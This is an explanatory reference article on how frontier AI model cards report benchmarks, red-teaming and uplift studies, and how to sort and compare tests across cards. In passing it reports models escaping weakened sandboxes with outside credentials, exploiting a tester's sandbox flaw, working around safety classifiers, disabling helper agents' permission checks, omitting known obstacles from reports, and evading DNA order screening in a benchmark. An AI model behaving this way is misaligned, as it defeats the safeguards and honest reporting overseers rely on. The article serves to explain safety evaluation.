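# Evaluation methods in frontier AI model cards: benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

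## What a model card is and the three ways of testing it reports

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model and reports how it performed in testing. Developers usually publish the card with the model. Anthropic and OpenAI title theirs "system card", and the term model card covers those documents too. The cards most relevant to safety are those for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers use these cards to present their evidence on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and on how it behaves when it works unsupervised.

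Most of the evidence on misuse comes from automated benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. The differences are easiest to see when all three test whether a model could help a novice do something dangerous in biology.

### One question, three tests

A benchmark is an exam for the model. One of the best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes it as 322 scenario-based questions about practical laboratory knowledge, written by virologists with doctorates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026 got about 61% of the questions right, excluding any it refused, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. So the model has practical knowledge that most specialists lack.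 The result doesn't show whether a novice would know what to ask the model, notice a wrong answer, or be able to do the laboratory work.

In red-teaming, a person interacts with the model directly. SecureBio's virologists also questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand to find out what it knew about research with both peaceful and harmful uses and how willing it was to answer high-risk questions. A person who gets a vague reply can rephrase the request or supply a missing fact, which a fixed exam doesn't allow. The results are partly concrete cases and partly expert opinion. According to Zhang, the exercises on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model speeds up research but doesn't produce truly novel insights. Experts formed that opinion, and they can spot and repair the model's mistakes, so their success with it is weak evidence of how well a novice would do.

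An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people, by comparing those who have it with those who do not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one that Anthropic ran in 2025. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In such a trial, a gap between the groups' scores means that access to the model improved the written plans, but it does not mean that anyone could have carried them out.

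Who the participants are matters as much as the gap. Zhang reports a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley that recruited actual novices. Those with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as those with internet search alone. This study comes closest to answering the question as posed, though knowledge tasks still differ from laboratory work.

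Scores from different methods can look alike even though they measure different things. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test and that people who used an agentic version of it in a virology uplift trial scored a mean of 0.68. The test score measures the model's own answers, while the trial score measures work that people did with the model's help and means little without the control group's score of 0.27.

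### The methods defined

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software runs and scores. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail or reveal a dangerous ability, adapting their attempts to its responses. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

| | Automated benchmark | Red-teaming | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|
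| Who takes part | The model alone, on tasks that people wrote beforehand | Experts, or attack programs, working against the model | Participants with the model, participants without it, and graders |
| What the tester holds fixed | Tasks, scoring rule and test settings | The goal and the time or number of tries; the attempts themselves vary | Task, time limit and grading; only access to the model differs |
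| What the tester measures | Share of tasks the model gets right | Whether, and how often, an attempt succeeds; the experts' view of the help they got | The gap in performance between the groups |
| What the method gives up | Realism: no user follows up, misunderstands or gives up | Repeatability: a different team may find different things | Low cost and speed, and often precision, since groups are small |

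The main trade-off is between speed and realism. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its member developers' practice, testers can run automated evaluations relatively quickly but often learn only part of what a model can do, while expert red-teaming and uplift studies take people and time but produce evidence that applies better outside the test. Time is often short. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. A trial with recruits, a control group and independent graders is harder to fit into such a schedule than a benchmark. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven developers and found one, at Anthropic.

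Benchmarks are also easier to repeat than red-teaming or uplift studies. A developer can run the same benchmark on this year's model and next year's and, if the settings match, compare the two scores. Zhang notes that red-teaming results depend heavily on who did the probing and what resources they had, and that uplift results depend on the choice of participants, the length of the trial and the tasks.

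The term benchmark also covers automated agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to work through many steps. For example, SecureBio's ReproBAIT requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. This counts as a benchmark because the task is fixed and no person takes part while it runs, although it looks far more like real work than an exam question does. The result measures what the model can do by itself, not how much it would help a beginner.

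Some tests are hard to classify. Sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting its refusals is a benchmark, even though the subject is misuse. If a program rewrites each request after a refusal, the test is red-teaming. A harder case is the timed biology exercise in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes at length. Participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model, and graders then estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. This comparison is about uplift, but no control group measured the time needed without the model, so the result deserves less trust than one from a trial.

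### Where the document came from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They worried that organisations were already using models in hiring, medicine and policing with little idea of where those models failed. Their leading example was face recognition. Joy Buolamwini found that commercial systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

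Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They asked developers to state what the model was for and what it was not for, an idea the paper traces to the warning labels on food and toys. They also asked for performance to be broken down by group and condition, such as age, sex, skin type or camera, and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide serious failures on, for example, older women or poorly lit photographs. The paper included two finished cards, for models that detect smiles and toxic comments.

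Each of those models does only one thing. A developer can list nearly all the sensible uses and relevant groups for a smile detector, but not for a model that writes software, advises on experiments and operates a computer. The danger that worries the developer of such a model may also have nothing to do with uneven accuracy. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, criticizes the 2019 template because it predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessment.

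Developers still use the name "model card", but the document's content and purpose have changed. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluations for severe risks begin on page 166, and the biology results alone include virology tasks, two uplift trials and expert red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its tests by type of danger and by the level of danger each test is meant to detect, whereas the 2019 template sorted results by groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether a model suited their own use. A frontier card still does some of that, but much of it now explains the developer's judgement about how dangerous the model is and which precautions it needs.

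### Card, safety framework and risk report

That judgement refers to the developer's safety framework, which is its standing policy on severe risks. In it the developer sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and explains how testing will inform release decisions. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Zhang counted twelve developers with a published framework in April 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

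The card applies the framework to one release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. It places both models in the GPT-6.2 release at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, according to passages from the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

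A risk report is broader than a model card and closer to an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers several models together. Its part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, describes how harm might occur, then defends eight numbered claims and lists limitations before giving an overall assessment. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 a month later, it wrote in the card that catastrophic risk from misalignment "remains" low and referred to the August report. The card gives the new test results and the verdict, but most of the reasoning that connects them is elsewhere.

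### What a result is about

Each result in a model card concerns the model's ability, its conduct, or its safeguards. Ability is what the model can do when a tester tries to get its best performance. Conduct is what it does in a given situation. Safeguards are measures against misuse, including refusal training, access limits, monitoring, and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers).

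A good result on one kind of test does not imply a good result on the others. The research non-profit METR (2026) tested ability when it assessed how Opus 5.5 might affect AI research and development, mainly by looking at its performance on long, difficult tasks. METR added that its summary did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic tested the conduct of Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company deliberately weakened the sandbox, the model's closed environment, and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, but a low rate like this does not rule out that the model is very capable.

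It also matters whether a result describes the model alone or the deployed system, which includes everything the developer puts around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) separates the two, listing safety training under the model and measures such as sandboxing and limits on network access under the product. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model, but that Fable is open to anyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is available only on application. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's classifiers block a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. A biology score for the underlying model is therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public would get from Fable.

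For this reason, readers should check whether the safeguards were on or off. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards on and off, using a benchmark that measures how well an agent can evade DNA order screening. All the variants used the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training).

- With no biological safeguards at all, the model scored 69.8%. This is a measure of ability.
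- With every production safeguard on, it refused all the requests. This is a measure of the deployed system.
- With the classifiers off and the model's own refusal training left in place, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

All three results are correct. A card that reported only the second would omit a weakness that matters whenever someone bypasses the classifiers or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer.

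An ability score also depends on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Testers apply much of this through a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and records its answers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. A high score on a sound test shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may come from a missing ability, a poorly designed harness, too small a budget or a refusal that the scoring software counted as a wrong answer.

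Finally, a score needs a baseline to be meaningful. The model's 61% on the virology test would look mediocre on a school exam, but it looks alarming next to the experts' 21.6%. It looks like a small step up from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship, which scored roughly three percentage points lower. Comparing the model with experts helps show whether it could stand in for scarce specialists, and comparing it with the earlier model helps show whether the new release changes the risk. Neither baseline is enough for the question about the novice, which requires comparing a novice who uses the model with other novices who have only the internet.

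## Sorting a card's evaluations and comparing them with earlier cards

A frontier card can contain results from dozens of tests, which different people ran on different versions of the model. Before judging any of the results, it helps to list the tests and record six facts about each:

1. Method: a benchmark, red-teaming, an uplift study or something else.
2. Subject: the model's ability, its conduct or its safeguards.
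3. Tester: who ran the test, and on what terms.
4. Checkpoint: which saved version of the model they tested.
5. Safeguards: which ones were on.
6. Baseline: what the tester compared the result with.

Two such lists, made from the cards for successive models, also show what the developer has added, dropped or changed.

### Filling in the list

The method column needs an "other" option because some of the evidence in a card doesn't come from a test. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes findings from monitoring the model's use inside the company, on tasks that weren't set as tests. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model did things like work around a safety classifier or start helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Feedback that OpenAI collected from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 also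 belongs under "other". It doesn't count as red-teaming because the partners were trying the model on their own work, and OpenAI ran separate red-teaming for biology and cybersecurity.

Chapter titles can mislead when you fill in the subject column. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a part on "deceptive alignment", with five tests of whether the model could get around oversight and seven of how well it reasoned about itself and its situation. In a July 2025 comparison of how seven developers tested for dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute noted that these tests measured capabilities, not propensities. They therefore belong under ability, even though the danger that prompted them is misconduct.

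Readers learn little from an outside tester's name unless they also know the terms of the work. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks for its capability testing. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR examined whether AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's research, not whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Someone who writes only "METR" in the tester column could later mistake the assessment for a general audit.

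Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results in the Mythos 5.1 card come from the final version of the model. Outside testers often have to start with an earlier version. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If METR thought the stronger version unlikely to automate Anthropic's research fully, the same should hold for the weaker one. But a finding about the early version's honesty or obedience might not apply to the released one, because later training can make a model's conduct better or worse.

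The name "Mythos 5.1" beside a score in the September card doesn't establish which safeguards were on, so a reader recording them has to look for a description of the set-up. In the card's summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with "more permissive safeguards". A few pages later, where it explains which version it used for which tests, it describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for testing, which it used for a test on covert influence campaigns.

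How much a model seems to have improved can depend heavily on which model it is compared with. Help Net Security lists how often five Claude models used files or credentials from outside their sandbox in Anthropic's escape tests. The rate for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%, far below Mythos 5's 39% but almost the same as Opus 5.5's 3.3%. Comparisons with other companies' models need extra care because Anthropic generally takes those figures from the companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, so the results may come from different harnesses.

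It also helps to record the date of the file, since developers correct cards after publication. Anthropic released its card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a chart of scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It soon replaced those scores with scores on a set held back from developers. It also corrected its account of the training data, which had included a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. Anyone working from the first version would have recorded scores on a test whose questions the model may have seen. The corrections to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 were smaller, but one changed the tester column by adding a credit to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, for its part in the Virology Capabilities Test.

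### Biology and cybersecurity in one card

The Mythos 5.1 card is a good one to practise on because its contents list is detailed and its results stayed relevant. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that the new model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its biological and chemical evaluations. The table sorts the biology and cyber parts of the Mythos 5.1 card by method and subject, with page counts taken from the contents list.

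| Tests in the Mythos 5.1 card | Method | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run tests in biology and chemistry | Red-teaming or uplift study, depending on the design | Ability | 2 |
| Automated tests for CB-1 (help with known weapons) | Benchmark | Ability | 3 |
| Automated tests for CB-2 (help with novel weapons): RNA design, and predicting whether a virus shell will assemble | Benchmark | Ability | 8 |
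| ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym | Benchmark | Ability | 6 |
| Coverage of cyber safeguards: harmful requests, finding vulnerabilities, defensive coding | Benchmark | Safeguards | 3 |
| Robustness of cyber safeguards, tested internally and externally | Red-teaming | Safeguards | 4 |

In most of these rows, Anthropic tested the final version of the model. The main baselines in the cyber ability tests are Mythos 5, which the new model matched or exceeded, and Opus 5, which it beat on almost every test.

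Sorting the biology evidence shows eleven pages of automated tests and two pages of tests involving people. Yet Anthropic made a claim about people when it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The imbalance doesn't make that judgement wrong, and the judgement errs on the side of caution. But the two pages are the most relevant for a reader who wants to know how much the model would help such a person.

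Human-run tests are the hardest to classify. A test is an uplift study if another group did the same task without the model. It is closer to red-teaming if experts worked with the model and then gave their opinion of it. Anthropic's biology exercises for Mythos 5.2 fall in between because they used graders' estimates in place of a second group. Such an exercise is best filed under "other", with a note that it lacks a control group, because counting it as an uplift study would overstate the developer's rigor.

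The two kinds of cyber safeguard test are easy to confuse. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards respond correctly to a range of requests, including harmless ones they should let through. Robustness tests measure whether a determined person can get past the safeguards, which is called a jailbreak. Anthropic reported that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This result has no bearing on how good the underlying model is at hacking.

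Searching the whole document for a danger works better than reading one chapter, because some relevant results appear far from where a reader would look. Near the end, among the tests of general usefulness, the same card has five pages of life-science benchmarks on protein design and laboratory protocols. Anthropic presents them as evidence of progress in science, but the same abilities matter for biological risk. Results relevant to cybersecurity appear in both the chapter on agents, which covers malicious use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the alignment chapter. The alignment chapter has a test of whether the model attempts cyberattacks outside its assigned scope, and a report that the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it wasn't meant to see.

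A test can also be easy to classify but uninformative. To assess covert influence campaigns, Anthropic had the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 run one against simulated people. This is a benchmark of the model's ability with safeguards off. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores were too near the maximum to be informative) and the targets weren't human. The list should include that verdict beside the score.

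### Setting two cards side by side

Once each card's tests are listed, the next step is to match them across cards, but names are unreliable for this. Mowshowitz points out that the Binary Exploitation Benchmark in the Mythos 5.2 card is the test that Anthropic used to call OSS-Fuzz. A reader matching by name would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped one test and introduced another. A test may also keep its name while its tasks change. The capability chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card, for example, includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 and a corrected edition of the physics test CritPT. Scores on different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable until somebody has run the same model on both.

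The labels for verdicts also change between cards. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3" when it released the model in May 2025, while its 2026 cards refer to CB-1 and CB-2. The labels come from different versions of Anthropic's policy, so a reader tracking the company's view of biological risk has to compare their definitions.

Even when everything matches, comparing each card only with the previous one can hide a large change. Anthropic releases models so often that it now presents much of its risk assessment as an update to an earlier one. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that old arguments will stay in use too long as each small weakening is dismissed. His concern seems right to me, because several modest changes in a year can add up to a large one that no single card would show.

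 The remedy is to keep a list for a card about a year old and compare the new model with that one as well.

### What counts as one test

Comparing cards over several years requires counting tests, and the count depends on what qualifies as one test. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, for example, both Anthropic and OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reported 58 for Claude 4, in five groups. OpenAI reported 100 for o3, as one set with three levels of difficulty. Counting each group as one test would give Anthropic five tests and OpenAI one, although OpenAI used more puzzles.

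The counts below treat a named test or suite as one, however many tasks, categories or levels it has, and leave out any test for which the developer gave no result. Meta stated in its Llama 4 card that it had run expert-designed tests and red-teaming for chemical, biological and similar weapons, as well as tests of automated cyberattacks. It gave no details or figures, so its count is zero in both areas.

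Applied to the institute's lists for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, the rule gives these totals:

- Claude 4 had 18 entries: fourteen benchmarks, two red-teaming exercises, one uplift study and a survey of Anthropic's own staff.
- OpenAI's o3 had eleven entries, all of them benchmarks.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven entries: six benchmarks and one set of open-ended assessments led by experts.

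### How the mix changed from 2020 to 2026

The next table extends the comparison across six years, using this reference's own classification rather than a published count. It gives numbers only for the two 2025 cards, and only for the three areas of severe risk just described.

| Document | Benchmarks | Tests involving people | Tests of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | More than two dozen language datasets | Readers tried to spot machine-written news | Probes for bias |
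| GPT-4 system card and report (March 2023) | Academic exams and language tests | Red-teaming by more than 50 outside experts | Mainly harmful answers and bias |
| Claude 3 (March 2024) | General tests, plus biology, cyber and autonomy tasks | Red-teaming and a small uplift comparison in biology | Mainly refusals and bias |
| o1 (December 2024) | General and severe-risk tests | Red-teaming, some of it external | External tests for scheming |
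| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 11 | 0 | External tests for scheming |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 14 | 2 red-teaming, 1 uplift | A 29-page alignment assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Automated biology tests, among others | Expert red-teaming and two uplift trials in biology | An alignment assessment |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 (September and November 2026) | Biology, cyber and AI self-improvement tests | Red-teaming by SecureBio's virologists (GPT-6.2) | Alignment tests and tests of how easily the model can be monitored |
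| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Tests including one on 1,829 known software flaws | Two biology exercises without a control group | More than 1,800 sandbox scenarios, among others |

Benchmarks were the most numerous kind of test throughout, which is unsurprising because they are easy to repeat and help sell the product. The capability chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card alone has more than thirty. But benchmarks no longer take up the most space in every card. In that card, the capability chapter is 40 pages long and the alignment assessment is 49.

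The purpose of the benchmarks changed more than their number. The GPT-3 paper used them to show that one large model could handle many language tasks with only a few examples. By 2024, developers were also using them to look for dangerous abilities, because their new safety frameworks committed them to testing for these. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

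According to the usual account, red-teaming became standard in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had outside experts probe its image generator DALL-E 2 before releasing it in April 2022, and later that year Anthropic published almost 39,000 attacks that people had written against its models. The main cause was probably that a chatbot accepts any request from anyone, so no developer can write a fixed test for every misuse. Politics then reinforced the practice when seven AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that both insiders and outsiders would red-team their models before release.

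Red-teaming has since become more specialised. The experts who probed GPT-4 looked for almost any kind of harm, whereas OpenAI's exercises for GPT-5.5 targeted advanced biology and cybersecurity, and the robustness tests in the Mythos 5.1 card targeted one layer of safeguards. A row marked "red-teaming" can therefore cover quite different work in 2023 and 2026.

Uplift studies arrived around 2024. In January of that year, ten months after the GPT-4 card, OpenAI published a separate article on a study in which 100 people worked on biological-threat tasks, half with GPT-4 and half with only the internet. Anthropic included a small comparison of this kind in the Claude 3 card in March. The demand for these studies came from the safety frameworks, under which developers assess whether a model gives real help to a person who wants to do harm.

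The studies stayed rare. Anthropic reported one biology trial for Claude 4 in 2025 and one for Opus 4.5, and two each for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in 2026. Cost and time explain part of this. Another likely reason is that the open question has changed. A trial with novices helps a developer decide whether a model makes known weapons more accessible. Once Anthropic treats its models as having that ability, another such trial can't change the decision. The question now is whether a model can replace rare experts. Testing that requires expert participants, who are harder to recruit in large numbers.

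Conduct testing certainly grew in 2025 and 2026, but the claim that growth in those years came from agent tasks and tests of conduct is only partly right. The Future of Life Institute called the alignment assessment in the Claude 4 card the first comprehensive one in the industry. That 29-page assessment covered deception, hidden goals and deliberate underperformance, among other things. The one for Mythos 5.1 took 49 pages, and another 13 pages covered the model's safety as an agent. OpenAI also expanded its conduct testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often its monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour.

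Anthropic's Claude 4 card has 122 pages, and its Mythos 5.1 card has about 210. The alignment assessment accounts for 20 of the roughly 88 extra pages, and the material on severe risks grew from 36 pages to about 45. Other topics account for around two-thirds of the growth. The newer card has 40 pages on general capabilities and 27 on the model's welfare, meaning whether it might have experiences that matter morally.

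Agent tasks are spread across the chapters rather than grouped in their own. Cybersecurity evaluations have moved from puzzles to real software. Anthropic tested Claude 4 on capture-the-flag challenges and a few simulated networks, and Mythos 5.2 on rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Older tests had become too easy. Mowshowitz describes ExploitBench, one of the four cyber tests in the September card, as essentially saturated by November.

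Developers moved towards testing conduct for two reasons. First, customers and the developers' own staff began giving models long tasks with access to files, tools and networks, so a lapse in conduct could do damage without any malicious user. Second, lapses occurred, and in the Mythos 5.1 card Anthropic cited recent disclosures about its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the company had broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

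Developers may also be testing more because models are increasingly aware of being tested. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-6 Astra card that this awareness limits how much its alignment evaluations can show about behaviour outside tests. A developer that trusts each test less has a reason to add other kinds of evidence, such as monitoring of real use.

### Why length is a poor measure

Anthropic's cards grew quickly for about a year. The Claude 4 card had 122 pages, and the Opus 4.5 card, published in November 2025, had 150, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The next card, for Opus 4.6, came out in February and had 212 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, had 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The September card was about a third shorter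 than that.

By September Anthropic had published its August risk report and could refer to it instead of repeating the argument, so we can't conclude that it had a third less evidence than in June. Other developers also spread their evidence over several documents. In 2025 Google's 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a 45-page technical paper on stealth and situational awareness, and OpenAI kept a running set of safety results on a separate website.

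Long cards can also devote a smaller share of their pages to severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's page counts make this easy to check:

| Model (developer) | Length of card or report | Pages on severe risks | Pages on external tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |
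| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 22 | None | None listed |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 12.5 | None | None listed |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | None | None listed |

About half of OpenAI's card covered severe risks, compared with about 30% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's card was a quarter as long but had more pages on external tests. Anthropic still reported more in total, including the only uplift study. DeepSeek's report was longer than Google's card but had no safety evaluations.

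A model card can spend a page on a test without giving the result. Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, in late 2025, repeatedly mentioned a test but withheld the result. He made the same complaint about several passages in the 150-page Opus 4.5 card. Developers can have good reasons for withholding a result, especially in biology, where details might help an attacker. But readers can't weigh a result they haven't been given, so the test should go on the list with its result marked as missing.

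The number of tests for which a reader can fill in all six columns is a better measure of a card than its length. A reader can learn more from one well-described trial with a control group than from twenty pages of benchmarks on which every recent model does well.

### Late and missing cards

In the institute's comparison, four of the seven developers had published quantitative results or at least a description of tests for dangerous capabilities. The other three had published neither, so the quality of any testing could not be judged. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3, and xAI reported no safety evaluations in the model's announcement. DeepSeek described how it built R1 but reported no safety tests. Zhipu AI gave one page to safety in its GLM-4 report and covered none of the severe risks.

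Other cards came out after their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card in April. It regarded the release as a preview and promised a fuller technical report once the models were generally available. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

A company can postpone or skip the card for a model people are already using by calling the model "experimental" or "not frontier". A late card can still help researchers, but not anyone deciding whether to adopt the model on release day. It therefore makes sense to record both the day people could first use each model and the day its card appeared.

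If a model has no card, its developer may have run no tests, or may have run them and kept the results private. An outsider can't tell which, so the missing card shouldn't count as evidence that the model is either safe or dangerous.

### Differences between developers in late 2026

Publishing a model card had become more common by late 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index that presents model cards as trading cards for comparison, has 28 entries from nine developers. They include Grok 4.6 from xAI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both dated August 2026. xAI and DeepSeek were the two companies without safety results in the 2025 comparison.

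| Developer | Entries in the Free Systems index |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| Meta | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Mistral | 2 |
| Thinking Machines | 2 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 |
| xAI | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |

The entries shouldn't be read as a ranking of openness, because the index is a selection and leaves out some models that had cards, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. It also counts models rather than documents, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate entries despite sharing a card. An entry for Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4-Pro shows that there is something to read, which is progress, but not that the developer tested for severe risks or reported what it found. The same caution applies to Meta's three Muse models and to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reader comparing these models with Claude or GPT-6 should first check which severe risks the card covers and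 whether it gives results for them, since that is where developers differed in 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most entries, and their cards differ in length and scope. Anthropic's are long, with numbered pages, and cover subjects that others rarely do, such as the model's welfare. OpenAI's are shorter. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called that model's card stingy after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Even so, the GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems.

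A shorter card can be at least as candid as a longer one. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI had released to the public at that level. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this instead of avoiding the question. He was much more critical of Anthropic's decision, in the Mythos 5.2 card, that its model had not reached the comparable threshold for AI research. OpenAI also plainly reported unfavourable changes, including that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

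The two companies also organise their evidence differently. OpenAI puts its severe-risk tests first, grouped by danger and level, then covers safeguards, general behaviour and alignment. Anthropic's card puts biology under the Responsible Scaling Policy but gives cybersecurity its own chapter, which includes tests of both ability and safeguards. Comparing the two cybersecurity chapters directly would therefore compare OpenAI's ability tests with Anthropic's mix of ability and safeguard tests. Sorting both cards by subject first avoids this problem.

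## Reading benchmark scores

A benchmark score depends on the tester's choices about the questions, the software and the marking. Two testers can run a test with the same name on the same model and get very different results without either making a mistake, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know those choices.

### From test question to printed score

The tester first chooses the questions. Many benchmarks come in several versions, and testers often use only part of one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. A model card should give the version and the number of questions, and explain why any were left out. Leaving out hard questions raises the score, as does leaving out questions with images if the model reads images poorly.

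The prompt is the text around each question. It can include worked examples or tell the model to reason before answering, and both usually raise scores. In a sample entry for OLMo 2, a small open model, *EvalCards* lists 85.1% on a school mathematics test with eight worked examples in the prompt. The score of another model tested without examples wouldn't be comparable. The card should state how many examples the model saw and what instructions it got.

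For agent tasks, the score also depends on the harness and the budget it allows. A bigger budget usually helps because the model can recover from its mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let some models use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on a simulated network attack. For several older models, it continued only five of fifteen runs beyond 10 million. A card should list the tools and the limits, since a model that failed at 10 million tokens might have succeeded with more.

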